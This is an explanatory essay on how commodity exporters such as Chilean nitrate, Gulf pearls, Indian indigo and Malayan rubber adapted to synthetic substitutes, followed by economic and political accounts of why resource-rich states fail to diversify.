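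The slump in sales explains most of the mining job losses between 1928 and 1933, since production fell by 86.6% and employment by 86%. Sater instead attributes a loss of more than 85% of mining jobs to the Guggenheim process.

The Great Depression struck in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the invention caused. *Evolution of the Economy*, from the US Library of Congress's Country Studies, puts Chile's GDP in 1932 at less than half its 1929 level and notes that the League of Nations considered Chile the country hardest hit. World demand for all fertiliser fell in the Depression and then recovered, but synthetic nitrogen prevented Chile from regaining its old share. A smaller nitrate industry survived, and by the start of the Second World War it had "regained its footing", according to *Fertilizer for Victory*.

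### Factories in the centre, copper in the north

Chile's nitrate miners and works were in the northern desert provinces of Tarapacá and Antofagasta, while the company offices, banks and merchants were in Santiago and the port of Valparaíso. Rodríguez-Morales used figures transcribed from statistical yearbooks to follow industry in up to 24 provinces from 1909 to 1951, and asked how each region would have developed without the nitrate collapse.

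The main method, synthetic control, compares the affected region with a weighted mix of other provinces that followed a similar path before the shock. Any later gap between them is the estimated effect of the shock. A variant of the method puts more weight on changes than on levels. Rodríguez-Morales also repeated each test with the shock starting in 1928 instead of 1931.

Industry grew strongly in Santiago and Valparaíso. Production, wages and the value of factory assets rose by roughly one to two log units relative to the comparison region, ending about 2.7 to 7.4 times higher. New firms opened and existing ones expanded, but mostly in branches the two provinces already had, such as chemicals, textiles and metalworking. An index of how concentrated industry was across branches fell slightly, and the fall was not statistically significant in the variant method. Whether this counts as diversification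 depends on the measure, since the two provinces gained a great deal of output that no longer depended on selling nitrate but few new kinds of industry.

In the north, industry overall showed no significant change, and the estimates for output and wages were mostly negative. The most consistent result for the region was a rise of about 7% in industry's concentration across branches. Only food processing and papermaking grew, and they were too small to absorb many miners. Copper output rose instead, in work that needed similar skills. The large copper mine at Chuquicamata, in Antofagasta, had opened in 1915, before the nitrate collapse. Copper later replaced nitrate as Chile's main export.

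These results deserve caution. The study is so far an extended abstract, and Rodríguez-Morales describes some of the evidence on mechanisms as preliminary. The estimated effect on an index of industrial scale in the centre is 1.9 standard deviations with standard synthetic control but 1.0 with the variant. Santiago was the capital and the country's largest market, and no mix of smaller provinces resembles it closely. If González Miranda and colleagues are right about 1919, the supposedly normal years before the shock include a decade of nitrate crisis.

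Rodríguez-Morales raises another difficulty. When exports collapsed, Chile could no longer pay for imports, so local factories gained customers who had previously bought foreign goods. Comparing provinces does not remove this effect, because a shortage of imports would help provinces with the most factories more than others. The growth may therefore reflect the import shortage more than a better use of capital that had left nitrate. The factories grew by selling to the home market behind high trade barriers, and this growth did not earn foreign currency to replace the lost exports.

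The state built on this inward turn. President Pedro Aguirre Cerda founded a development corporation, CORFO, in April 1939, eight years after the collapse. German producers were already selling synthetic nitrate more cheaply than the natural kind in 1922, seventeen years earlier, according to Ahumada. *La Corporación de Fomento a la Producción y la modernización económica* (Nazer Ahumada, 2016) traces the idea for CORFO to a draft that a rival candidate requested during the 1938 election campaign. An earthquake in January 1939 killed more than 5,000 people and allowed the government to pass the CORFO proposal together with a reconstruction law, though it cleared the Senate by a single conservative vote. Chile's industrial programme still relied partly on mineral rent, because some of its money came from an extra 10% tax on copper companies' profits.

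Manufacturing grew by almost 7% a year from 1937 to 1950, according to Country Studies, so output more than doubled. Many of the new firms later proved inefficient and survived only because of tariffs and subsidies.

Chile therefore only partly supports the view that restructuring follows loss. Most of the growth in manufacturing came after the loss, but it was in places that already had factories, banks and managers. Riveros also puts industrial growth at 6% a year in the three years before the Depression. The north, which had little besides mining, did not develop a new industrial base in the twenty years the study covers.

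### Pearls in the Gulf

Before oil, the small Gulf sheikhdoms mainly exported natural pearls. A British survey of 1907 counted about 74,000 men on some 4,500 pearling boats. In Japan, Kokichi Mikimoto had learned in 1893 to make oysters grow half-round pearls, and he and other inventors developed a way to grow round ones over the next two decades. Round cultured pearls reached jewellers in London and Paris around 1920. In 1921 they caused a scandal in London because dealers could not tell them from natural pearls by eye.

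The pearl trade held up during the 1920s and collapsed from about 1930, when the Depression cut demand for luxuries. Exporters therefore had about nine years after the London scandal to prepare. Bahrain banned cultured pearls, which protected the reputation of Gulf pearls but could not control what jewellers sold abroad. British officials in Bahrain also reformed the system of debts that bound divers to their captains, but neither measure created another export.

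Oil was the main replacement for pearls, and its timing depended on geology, concessions and the war. Bahrain first exported it in 1934, Kuwait in 1946, Qatar in 1949 and Abu Dhabi only in 1962. Losing the pearl trade was not enough to produce a new economy in Abu Dhabi during those three decades. Its people remained very poor, and many left to find work elsewhere in the Gulf. Qatar's population fell from perhaps 27,000 in 1907 to around 16,000 by the late 1940s. Dubai did better without oil because it imported goods and resold them to neighbouring countries. Its rulers had attracted merchants with low customs duties since the early 1900s, well before the pearl market failed.

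### Indian indigo

Indigo is a blue dye that planters in Bengal and Bihar extracted from a leafy crop. The German chemist Adolf von Baeyer first synthesised it in 1880, but his method cost too much for commercial use. BASF spent 17 years and about 18 million marks finding a cheaper one, and began selling synthetic indigo in 1897. The world produced roughly 19,000 tonnes of plant indigo that year and only about 1,000 tonnes in 1914.

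The planters had 17 years between the laboratory synthesis and the first sale. They probably had less useful warning than that, because an observer in 1880 could reasonably have doubted that the synthetic dye would ever be profitable. They responded mainly by trying to improve the natural dye. They hired chemists, tried a higher-yielding variety of the plant from Java, and worked on better extraction. Yields rose, but the price of the synthetic dye kept falling.

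In the Champaran district of Bihar, planters had required tenants to grow indigo on part of their land. They passed much of the loss on to these tenants by demanding higher rents or cash payments to release them from the obligation. This practice led to Mohandas Gandhi's first major campaign in India, in 1917. Some estates switched to sugar cane and other crops. India as a whole hardly had to restructure, because indigo had made up only about a twentieth of its exports. The loss was severe for one region and a small group of investors, but not for the national budget or the balance of trade.

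### From rubber to palm oil in Malaya

Malaya, which gained independence in 1957 and became part of Malaysia in 1963, earned more than half of its export income from rubber around 1960. It also exported tin. From 1922 to 1928 the British authorities limited rubber exports from Malaya and Ceylon to raise the price. Growers in the Dutch East Indies stayed outside the scheme and expanded, much like the nitrate firms that refused to join the output cut of 1913. American buyers began to look for other supplies.

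Synthetic rubber became a credible threat to Malaya's exports during the Second World War. Japan occupied Malaya, and the United States raised its production of synthetic rubber from a few thousand tonnes in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. By the early 1960s the world used more synthetic than natural rubber, and the price of natural rubber roughly halved over that decade. Malaya thus had about twenty years between the wartime expansion and the worst of the price fall.

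Planters and the state both used this time. From the early 1950s the government used a levy on rubber exports to pay for replanting, mostly with rubber trees that yielded much more per hectare. A World Bank mission recommended in 1955 that Malaya broaden its agriculture. The next year the government founded the Federal Land Development Authority (FELDA), which cleared forest and settled landless families on the land. FELDA began with rubber and opened its first oil palm scheme in 1961. Private estates, which had grown oil palm commercially on a small scale since 1917, converted old rubber land to oil palm.

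Malaysia's oil palm area grew from about 55,000 hectares in 1960 to 260,000 in 1970 and more than a million in 1980. By the mid-1980s, palm oil exports earned more than rubber exports, and the country had also begun to export electronics.

Malaya's planters had several advantages over nitrate producers and pearl merchants:

- Oil palm grew on the same land as rubber and suited the same estate companies and many of the same workers, whereas a nitrate refinery or a pearling boat had few other uses.
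- Rubber trees need replacing after 25 to 30 years, so an owner had to decide what to plant next in any case.
- Synthetic rubber never took the whole market. Aircraft and heavy truck tyres still need natural rubber, so rubber income continued to pay for the change.
- The state collected the replanting levy while rubber was still selling, and settled new land on a scale that smallholders could not have managed.

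It is unclear how much synthetic rubber drove Malaysia's shift from rubber to oil palm. By the 1960s oil palm was more profitable than rubber on much of the land, so planters might have switched anyway. Because palm oil is also a farm commodity, the shift protected Malaysia against cheaper synthetic rubber but not against the price cycles of farm goods.

### Lead times compared

| Product | Credible warning | Loss of income | Lead time | Main replacement |
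|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrate, Chile | 1910–1913 | 1919–1931 | 6–21 years | Copper exports, manufacturing for the home market |
| Pearls, Gulf | about 1921 | about 1930 | about 9 years | Oil, between 1934 and 1962 |
| Indigo, India | 1880–1897 | 1897–1914 | up to 17 years before the first sale | Sugar cane and other crops |
| Rubber, Malaya | 1942–1945 | 1960s, partial | about 20 years | Palm oil |

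Malaya did better than Chile because its next product more closely matched the land, skills and firms that people already had, and because the old product still provided more income during the change. The warning was also easier to believe in Malaya, where planters could see large American factories already making the rival product. In Chile, Bertrand asked people to act on a forecast during a wartime boom. A longer lead time does not explain Malaya's better result, since Chile had about as long, counting to 1931, and spent it defending nitrate.

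### The cases that history forgets

Four cases are too few to show how often exporters adapt in time, and these four are a biased sample. Historians write about nitrate because it left abandoned towns in the desert and a national crisis. They write much less about exporters that had already shifted to other products when the old one lost its value, so a list of famous replacements contains too many failures.

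In the late 1920s raw silk earned more than a third of Japan's export income, and most of it went to the United States, largely for stockings. By the time nylon stockings went on sale there in 1940, silk's share of Japanese exports had dropped below a fifth. It fell partly because Japan was selling much more cotton cloth and other manufactures, and partly because silk prices collapsed in the Depression and silk faced competition from rayon, an earlier artificial fibre. Japan had built its other export industries before nylon existed, and nylon's arrival is seldom described as an economic disaster for Japan.

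Another reason the sample is biased is that it includes only products whose fate is known, which leaves out those still under threat, such as Botswana's diamonds. It also overrepresents complete replacement. More often, an invention takes part of the market and the old product survives at a lower price, as natural rubber did. Exporters in that position have more time and money to change than Chile had in 1931.

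## The economic explanation: resource booms crowd out other exports

When the pearl trade collapsed around 1930, the Gulf sheikhdoms had almost nothing else to sell, and northern Chile was in much the same position a year later. Economists attribute this lack of other exports partly to the resource itself. While it sells well, it raises the wages every other exporter has to pay, so the industries that might one day replace it shrink or never start. This could happen even in a well-run country with honest rulers.

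Crowding out is a narrower claim than the "resource curse", a term Richard Auty coined in 1993 for the idea that resource-rich nations tend to do worse in the long run than resource-poor ones. Krugman (2026), in *Is America Suffering from the "Resource Curse"?*, calls that idea "familiar though controversial". A country can grow richer on oil while losing its other exports, and Ross cites a review of statistical studies that found little convincing evidence that Dutch disease slows growth. Losing other exports still matters to a country whose resource may lose its value, even if growth stays healthy in the meantime.

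### One factory in a boom

Dutch disease takes its name from the Netherlands, where manufacturers struggled after large gas exports began in the 1960s. Corden and Neary (1982) built the standard model in *Booming Sector and De-Industrialisation in a Small Open Economy*. The model divides a country's economy into energy, manufacturing and services. The country is too small to influence the prices of energy and manufactures, which are set on world markets. Local supply and demand set the price of services, which in the model means anything people cannot import, such as haircuts and building work.

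An energy boom makes energy more profitable and draws workers out of factories in two ways. The resource movement effect occurs when energy firms offer higher wages and attract workers from factories and service firms. The spending effect occurs when people spend part of the new income on services. Because imports cannot meet the extra demand, service prices rise, which lets service firms raise wages and hire workers from factories too.

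Suppose a factory employs 200 people and makes 100,000 shirts a year, which it sells abroad at the world price of $10. The invented figures below, all in dollars, show how both channels affect the factory.

| | Before the boom | After energy firms hire | After people spend the new income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt sales | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cloth and other imported inputs | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
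| Yearly wage per worker | 2,000 | 2,200 | 2,600 |
| Wage bill | 400,000 | 440,000 | 520,000 |
| Left for the owner | 100,000 | 60,000 | −20,000 |

A building firm with identical costs could restore its profit by raising its prices 12%. The shirt factory cannot, because foreign buyers will order from another country if its price rises to $11.20. In the model, the owner keeps the machines and lays off workers until the remaining workers produce enough to cover the higher wage. In practice, the owner may also decide not to replace worn-out machines.

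The squeeze can also come through the currency. If oil sales push the currency up by 30% and the factory pays the same wages in local money, its wage bill in dollars is again $520,000. Economists call both versions a real appreciation, a rise in the price of services relative to goods that are traded across borders. Corden and Neary regard it as a symptom of the adjustment, although people often blame it as a separate cause.

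In this simplest version, where workers can change sector but machines cannot, manufacturing has to shrink. That is not a problem, because the boom raises national income and people can import their shirts. If an invention then makes the oil worthless, the process should reverse, with wages and the currency falling until making shirts is profitable again. This reasoning underlies the view that economies restructure after a loss.

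The case for worrying about Dutch disease therefore depends on lasting losses that Corden and Neary left out. Factories train workers, attract suppliers and win regular customers, and when factories close, a fall in wages does not bring these back. Chile's experience after 1931 fits this, because manufacturing grew mainly where there were already factories. But the argument assumes that people learn more in factories than in other work. Ross cites a model by Ragnar Torvik in which service firms learn as well, and the windfall eventually lowers the real exchange rate.

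### When the squeeze weakens

Corden and Neary found several cases in which a boom does less harm to manufacturing, or even helps it. If machines and buildings, as well as workers, can move between manufacturing and services, the result depends on which sector uses more capital per worker. Suppose manufacturing uses more. When energy firms hire workers away, service firms suffer most because they rely more on labour, and some of their capital moves into manufacturing, raising its output. The spending effect still reduces that output, so manufacturing could grow or shrink overall. When capital can move among all three sectors, manufacturing is certain to shrink only if its capital per worker lies between that of energy and that of services.

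Unemployment weakens the first channel as well. If people are out of work because wages cannot fall, energy firms can hire them without taking anyone from a factory.

Nearly all of these exceptions concern the hiring of workers, and oil and gas firms need few of them. Corden and Neary thought this hiring had a negligible effect in Britain, where North Sea oil affected the economy mainly through spending. The same is probably true of most oil states. If so, the model does not easily explain the slow growth of services that Lashitew and colleagues found, because service output falls in the model only if energy firms draw away enough workers to outweigh the extra demand.

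### Exports lost per dollar of resource revenue

A country that earns an extra dollar exporting oil or copper can export less of its other products, import more, or save the money abroad. Harding and Venables (2015), in *The implications of natural resource exports for non-resource trade*, estimated how the dollar divides among the three. They followed 41 net exporters of fuels, metals and ores from 1970 to 2006 and compared each country with itself in other years, so lasting differences in location or climate could not bias the estimates. They also controlled for worldwide events, the size of the non-resource economy and demand in foreign markets.

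Each extra dollar of resource exports was associated with 74 cents less of other exports and 23 cents more of imports, which leaves about 3 cents for saving. The version published in the *IMF Economic Review* in 2016 has the same two main figures. Harding and Venables measured the dollar value of other exports, so their result avoids the weakness of export shares.

The 74-cent estimate has a 90% confidence interval from 41 cents to $1.08. A country's other exports might affect how much oil or ore it sells, so Harding and Venables repeated the estimate using only changes in world resource prices, which a single exporter rarely controls, and got 71 cents. Comparing countries' long-run averages gave a smaller loss of 39 cents.

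Manufactures accounted for most of the loss, 46 cents against 17 cents for services and 6 cents for food and farm goods, although they made up less than half of other exports on average. Exports of goods that are cheap to ship fell most, presumably because their makers can easily produce elsewhere. Of 20 branches of manufacturing, only chemicals clearly gained, and chemical plants use oil and gas as raw materials. Chemicals would therefore offer little protection against an invention that replaced fossil fuels, unless the plants could use other raw materials.

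The effect also differs widely between countries. Harding and Venables estimated percentage changes and converted them into cents, using the average ratio of other exports to resource exports. When they split the sample in two, the more resource-dependent half lost 32 cents per dollar and the less dependent half lost 57 cents. Both figures are below 74 cents because the combined estimate applies one percentage and one ratio to two groups that differ in both. The more dependent countries lost more in percentage terms. A 10% rise in resource exports reduced their other exports by about 6%, compared with 1.5% in the less dependent countries. They lost fewer cents per dollar because their other exports were much smaller relative to their resource exports.

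In the earlier example, a country had 60 of oil exports and 40 of other exports. If its oil income doubled to 120, a loss of 74 cents per dollar would remove 44 of other exports, more than the country had. The percentage estimate for highly dependent countries instead implies that other exports would fall from 40 to about 26, raising oil's share of exports to 82%. The share would have reached 75% even if other exports had stayed at 40, so most of the rise from 60% comes from the increase in oil income, and crowding out adds about seven points.

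Good government did not protect countries from these losses. Harding and Venables calculated a loss of 96 cents per dollar for Chile, one of the best-governed countries in the sample, and 39 cents for Ecuador, which scored low on the rule of law. They explain this partly by the larger share of manufactures in well-governed countries' exports, which gives those countries more to lose.

Most of the loss came within a year, which is quick for a process that involves closing factories. Harding and Venables suggest that investors and currencies react to news of a discovery before the first shipment. Some firms may also divert goods to customers at home, who have more to spend. If so, exports would fall faster than output.

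That possibility would help reconcile their result with the 42-country comparison, in which resource wealth in the 1970s did not predict slower manufacturing growth afterwards. Both findings could also be right for other reasons. Dutch disease lowers the level of manufacturing, and a sector that has shrunk by a third can still grow at a normal rate. The comparison also begins in 1981, and cheaper oil over the following two decades should have eased the pressure on manufacturing. But the 42-country result counts against the stronger claim that an early boom damages manufacturing permanently, because factories that lost too much know-how in the 1970s to recover should have grown more slowly afterwards.

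### Price swings and the cost of investing

A second economic argument concerns unstable resource income. The shirt factory earns $100,000 in an ordinary year and loses $20,000 in a boom year. Anyone considering machines that last fifteen years has to guess how many of those years will be booms.

Ricardo Hausmann and Roberto Rigobon showed in 2003 how this could keep a country dependent on its resource. In their model, when oil spending falls in a country with export factories, builders and waiters can take factory jobs, so local prices hardly change. Once the factories have closed, these workers have no factory jobs to move into, and every change in oil spending moves local prices. Lenders then charge more for the added risk, which makes it harder to open new factories.

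Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2008), in *Volatility and the Natural Resource Curse*, tested the wider idea that unstable income does the harm. Across many countries, they found that resources on their own went with faster growth, but that unstable growth cancelled the benefit. This supports the first half of Hausmann and Rigobon's argument, that resource dependence brings harmful instability. The study measured growth in output per head, so it did not test the second half, that instability stops new exports from appearing.

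Hausmann himself later argued, in a 2010 study of Algeria with colleagues, that neither Dutch disease nor volatility could account for the country's extreme export concentration, according to Djimeu and Omgba's *Oil windfalls might not be the problem in oil-producing countries* (2018). Volatility is also the part of the problem that a state can most easily reduce, by saving in good years and spending in bad ones.

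### Which products come next

Even with low wages and steady prices, a country needs people who know how to make something else. In *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (2007), César Hidalgo, Bailey Klinger, Albert-László Barabási and Ricardo Hausmann tried to measure how far the skills behind one export help with another. They could not observe skills directly, so they looked at which products the same countries export. They counted a country as having an advantage in a product by the same comparison with world exports that Calzada Olvera and Spinola used. The closeness of two products p and q, which they call proximity, is

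φ(p,q) = N(p and q) / max[N(p), N(q)]

where N(p) is the number of countries with an advantage in p, and N(p and q) is the number with an advantage in both. If 30 countries have an advantage in shirts, 25 in trousers and 18 in both, the proximity is 18/30, or 0.6. *Shooting High or Low* (2018) gives a simple reading of the number: with a proximity of 0.6, a country that has an advantage in either product has at least a 60% chance of having it in the other.

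A second measure, density, captures how close a new product is to a country's existing exports. It adds up the product's proximity to each export in which the country has an advantage, then divides by the sum of its proximities to all products. If those exports account for 30% of the total, the density is 0.3. Economists use density to forecast which exports a country is likely to add, as in *Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025).

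Hidalgo and colleagues studied 775 products and found that countries tend to move into goods close to those they already export. Most of rich countries' products lie in a densely connected core, while poorer countries' products lie at the thinly connected edge. Most countries could reach the core only by making long jumps, which they seldom do. Malaya's change from rubber to palm oil was a short move of the kind that countries often make.

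Ross reports that crude oil has by far the lowest rating for complexity, a measure of how many countries can make a product and what else they export, and that it is the most isolated product on the map. Running an oil field teaches people little that helps them make shirts or car parts. The most closely related skills, such as drilling and offshore engineering, mostly serve other oil fields, so an invention that replaced oil would devalue them too.

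Oil may look isolated partly because of how the measure works, though. Geology determines which countries export oil, and their economies differ widely, so few products would regularly be exported alongside it even if the skills used to produce it were useful elsewhere. High oil prices also distort the measured advantage in other products, as with the textile exporter mentioned earlier, making those products look less related to oil. And if Dutch disease closes an oil state's factories, oil will seem unrelated to manufactures because of higher wages, regardless of workers' skills.

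Other evidence does suggest that oil is harder to diversify away from than other resources. Ross describes a study by Ahmadov of 65 developing countries with at least modest resource rents, in which oil was associated with less diversified exports, while coal, other minerals and forests were associated with more diversified ones. This fits the product-space argument, but oil's larger rents would also explain it, because they produce a larger spending effect.

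### American counties and Gulf migrants

Hunt Allcott and Daniel Keniston used census data to test for Dutch disease within the United States. During resource booms, manufacturing jobs and wages grew faster in counties with oil and gas, as Lashitew and colleagues report. Factories that sold to the resource industry or other local customers expanded, while those making highly tradable goods contracted. The contraction matches Harding and Venables's finding about products that are cheap to ship.

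Counties are a poor guide to how a boom affects a country. A county shares the dollar with the rest of the United States, so a local boom cannot raise its exchange rate much, and workers can move in freely from other parts of the country. The growth also came largely from firms whose customers depended on the boom, such as pipe makers. These firms gave the county more kinds of business, but many of them would fail if the wells did.

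Still, the American result shows how much Corden and Neary's conclusion depends on the assumption that a country has a fixed number of workers. That assumption fails even at the national level in the Gulf states, which recruit most of their workers abroad. *Windfalls and Pitfalls*, a study by Coulibaly, Omgba and Karanfil for the Saudi energy research centre KAPSARC, found that energy windfalls drew immigrants to the Gulf and that immigration raised manufacturing production in both the short and the long run. In the study's model, this holds even after allowing for the money migrants send home.

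Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, however, were still among the most concentrated tenth of exporters in 2010. If immigration largely solves the labour shortage, Gulf exports should have become more varied than those of other oil states. Migrants can keep factory wages down, but a bigger workforce does not by itself create firms that know how to sell abroad.

### Why similar exporters diverged

Crowding out helps explain why diversification stalled in the 1970s and why most oil producers' exports became more concentrated between 1998 and 2010. It does much less to explain why Malaysia and Gabon, which faced the same rise in the oil price in the 1970s, diversified to such different degrees.

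Djimeu and Omgba tested whether the effect of an oil boom on export concentration depends on what a country exported beforehand. They compared countries that produced oil in 1965 with countries that did not, over two periods of high prices, 1974–1980 and 2004–2010. On average, the gap in export concentration between the two groups widened during the booms by 0.14 on the Theil index, or about 3% of the typical score in 1965. When they split the countries at the median level of concentration in 1965, a boom raised the index by about 0.34 among those with more concentrated exports and had no effect among the rest. The 2019 version, in *Energy Economics*, reaches the same conclusion.

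Oil prices could produce some of this pattern without any crowding out. Doubling the price barely changes the index when oil is a small part of exports, but the index jumps when oil already dominates them. Djimeu and Omgba controlled for each country's oil production, changes in the oil price and, separately, oil's weight in GDP in 1970, and concluded that the effect was not automatic. None of these controls measures oil's share of exports directly, so some doubt remains.

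They also tested whether a large manufacturing sector in 1970 protected a country. Booms raised concentration by 0.23 where manufacturing was small, and by almost nothing where it was large. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so this test only weakly supports their explanation.

Their explanation is that a country with many exports already has business people who can put oil money to use and who have enough influence to steer some of it towards private firms. At independence in 1957, Malaysia earned 11% of its GDP from manufacturing and had several export products. Gabon had few firms of any kind. In 1974 its government set up a fund to invest part of the oil windfall in lasting industries, but there were too few businesses to absorb the money, and officials diverted it to public consumption and payments to supporters.

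This account is compatible with Dutch disease, since the same rise in wages may ruin a country's only shirt factory but merely reduce profits in a sector with hundreds of firms. But an explanation based on starting conditions leaves unexplained why some countries had so many more exporters in 1965, and it leaves little for a government to do once a boom has begun. Corden and Neary, whose model has no government, named another possible reason for the divergence. States usually take a large part of the rent in tax, so the size and even the direction of the spending effect depend on how they use the money.

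## The political explanation: rulers can lose by diversifying

How a state spends its resource rent depends partly on what its leaders stand to gain. In *Political Foundations of the Resource Curse*, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2005) argue that the apparent mistakes of countries in a resource boom are rational choices by politicians who want to stay in power. They cite the economist David Newbery, who remarked in 1986 that these mistakes are so large and obvious that advising such countries must be easy. If their argument is right, governments have ignored decades of advice to diversify because their leaders would have lost money or office by following it.

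### Governments that live without taxes

*How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (Chirkova 2017) credits the idea of the rentier state to the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy, who used it in 1970 to describe Iran under the last shah. A government that lives on taxes gains when its people produce more. If taxes take a fifth of the $10 million a year that a new factory adds to the economy, the government gets $2 million a year, which helps pay for the road and power line the factory needs. A government that lives on oil revenue and taxes almost nobody pays for the same road and power line but gets almost nothing back. The same would be true of a government that lives on any other large income that needs few workers, including rent from a handful of AI companies.

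The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi stressed in 1987 that in Arab oil states a few people produce the rent while most only share in spending it. Citizens then come to expect income from their nationality or connections more than from their work. Terry Lynn Karl, a political scientist, argued in a 1997 book on Venezuela and other oil exporters that oil money also shapes the state. Officials become skilled at handing out money but never learn to collect taxes, so the government borrows when prices fall. Chile's elite left its state with the same weakness when it stopped paying direct taxes during the nitrate boom.

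Ordinary citizens can have reasons to resist diversification too. Governments share out the rent through public jobs, high salaries, generous pensions and cheap fuel. Chirkova cites a World Bank estimate that the public sector employed up to 80% of Gulf citizens in the 1990s. Factories competing on the world market can rarely match public-sector pay.

Rentier theory explains why a government would neglect other industries, but not why it would oppose them. A ruler with plenty of oil money could still welcome factories that others pay for. Scholars also disagree about whether oil keeps autocrats in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that it did not.

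### New fortunes as a threat

Dunning (2005), in *Resource Dependence, Economic Performance, and Political Stability*, explains why rulers might oppose new industries outright. Diversification benefits rulers economically, but it also gives other people income that does not come from rulers, which they can use to fund rival parties, newspapers or soldiers.

Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year from oil and has a 90% chance of still being in office next year, so the ruler's expected income next year is 90. New industries would add 10 in taxes but would strengthen the opposition enough to cut that chance to 75%. Expected income would then fall to 82.5 (75% of 110), so the ruler would refuse even though the country would be richer. If the new industries cut the chance only to 85%, expected income would rise to 93.5 and the ruler would accept. In this hypothetical example, the decision depends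 on how much the new industries raise the risk of losing office as well as how much tax they bring in.

The new industrialists could in principle offer the ruler a secure and generous share of the gains, but neither side can make a binding promise. Once rich, the industrialists could back a rival, and a ruler who stays in power could seize their factories. Investors know this and stay away.

In Dunning's account, whether a ruler blocks diversification depends on how stable the resource market is, how strong the opposition is, and how large the private sector outside the resource already is. Price swings could push a ruler either way, because they make a second income more valuable but long investments harder to finance. Dunning illustrates the argument with Botswana, Zaire and Indonesia, and the contrast is sharpest between Zaire and Indonesia.

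### Zaire and Indonesia

Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the copper and cobalt exporter Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) from 1965 to 1997, captured and neglected sectors outside mining. In late 1973 the government seized foreign-owned shops, plantations and small factories and gave them to politicians, officials and other allies. Many of the new owners sold the stock and let the business close. By 1976 the government was inviting the former owners back. The road network also decayed, which hurt farmers and traders but made it harder for opponents to organise. According to an often repeated story, Mobutu told Rwanda's president, who was facing a rebel invasion, that building roads had been a mistake because the rebels were using them to advance.

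Chirkova reports that income per head fell by an average of 4% a year between 1971 and 1997, a total loss of about two-thirds. Politics does not explain all of the fall, because the copper price collapsed in the mid-1970s. The seizures also pleased nationalists and rewarded supporters, so fear of rivals was not the only motive. But the seizures show how quickly a ruler can destroy firms that might have produced new exports.

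In Indonesia, Suharto accepted new industries on a large scale. Ethnic Chinese families owned many of the biggest firms. The best-known owner was Liem Sioe Liong, whose group made cement and flour and ran a bank. Ethnic Chinese were around 3% of the population and faced discrimination and occasional violence, so the richest among them had little prospect of taking power and needed the president's protection. Suharto's own children also acquired large business interests. Foreigners, who could not vote and could leave, owned many of the textile and shoe factories that opened in the late 1980s.

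These owners brought Indonesia new exports without giving Suharto many new rivals. The arrangement lasted until the Asian financial crisis, when student-led mass protests forced him to resign in May 1998. Diversification did not cause the crisis, but the protesters came largely from cities that had grown with industry, and other autocrats could see that as a warning.

### Which industries a ruler can live with

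Indonesia's experience fits an argument by Arne Wiig and Ivar Kolstad, economists at the Chr. Michelsen Institute in Norway. In *If diversification is good, why don't countries diversify more?* (2012), they say that a more varied economy does not by itself bring better government, because whether institutions improve depends on which industries grow.

They contrast large farming estates with firms that depend on skilled workers. Land cannot leave the country, so it is easy to tax. Landowners may therefore resist democracy, because they expect voters to raise their taxes. Skilled workers and the firms that employ them can leave, and each depends on the other's cooperation. In the institute's summary, *Diversifying an oil rich economy*, Wiig says that conflict in such industries is too harmful for a ruling elite to risk unrest. An autocrat therefore has the most reason to obstruct the industries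 that are most likely to improve government.

A government can easily accept a land-based shift like Malaysia's from rubber to palm oil. The state chose who received land in FELDA's settlements, and the settlers became some of the governing party's most reliable voters.

Angola shows how a ruling family can profit from new sectors while exports remain concentrated in oil. Oil made up more than 97% of exports in 2011, and the Chr. Michelsen Institute found that concentration had risen since independence in 1975 and since the civil war ended in 2002. Mobile phones, banking and cement grew, and Isabel dos Santos, whose father was president from 1979 to 2017, held large stakes in a leading firm in each sector. In *Does diversification improve institutions in resource rich countries?*, a paper on Angola, Wiig and Kolstad (2012) argue that diversification improves institutions effectively only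 if it leaves politicians less room for patronage and rent seeking.

*Diversification and democracy* (2018) tests whether autocrats have reason to fear diversification. It uses data from 143 countries and relies on differences in soil fertility within each country, since varied soils favour varied crops and therefore varied exports. It finds that export diversification makes countries more democratic. Soil could also affect politics in other ways, such as by influencing where people settle, so the study controls for historical changes in land cover to reduce the risk of bias. Even if the result is right, it shows only that rulers have reason to fear diversification, not that this fear decides their economic policy.

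Since the rulers who would lose from diversifying control domestic policy, Wiig and Kolstad propose changing their incentives from abroad. Importing countries could tax the international oil trade to make oil less lucrative, and could encourage investment in factories by making it easier for oil exporters to sell them manufactures. But the tax would need agreement among importers that compete for the same oil.

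### Buying re-election with public jobs

Robinson and colleagues explain why a boom can shrink the rest of the economy even if the ruler has no quarrel with private business. In a simplified version of their model, which has the same title, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2013) let a ruler make two decisions before an election: how much of the resource to extract now, and how many supporters to hire. The ruler chooses whatever gives the highest expected income:

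p₁e − WG + Π(G) · [p₂R(e) − WG]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the resource prices before and after the election, e is the amount extracted now, and R(e) is what is left to extract later. W is the public wage, G is the number of supporters hired, and Π(G) is the ruler's chance of winning, which rises with hiring. The first part is the ruler's income before the election, and the second is the income afterwards multiplied by the chance of winning. In this simplified model, public workers earn more than private ones but produce nothing.

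As an invented example, suppose the rate of extraction is fixed and brings in 100 each term. With no hiring, the ruler has a 40% chance of winning, and every 5 spent per term on supporters' wages raises that chance by ten percentage points.

| Supporters' wages per term | Chance of winning | Ruler's expected income if the resource brings in 100 a term | Ruler's expected income if it brings in 120 a term |
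|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 142.5 | 172.5 |
| 15 | 70% | 144.5 | 178.5 |
| 25 | 90% | 142.5 | 180.5 |

At the lower price, the ruler does best by spending 15 on supporters. A lasting boom makes holding office worth more, and the best choice rises to 25. If the extra public workers would have produced 8 a term in private firms, the country gains 20 from the resource and loses 8 elsewhere, so it is richer but has a smaller private sector. This works like Dutch disease, except that the government, rather than the oil companies, draws workers away from other private firms.

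Where jobs win many votes, a resource boom can increase hiring so much that the country's total income falls, but the boom makes the country richer where voters, courts or civil service rules prevent such hiring. Robinson and colleagues argue that their model can therefore account for both Botswana and Venezuela. They think it also applies to dictators, who need supporters too.

The ruler also extracts too fast. A ruler with a 70% chance of winning values a barrel left for the next term at only 70% of its price. A lasting boom reduces this waste because the ruler hires more, feels safer and is more willing to wait. A brief boom increases it because the ruler sells as much as possible while the price is high.

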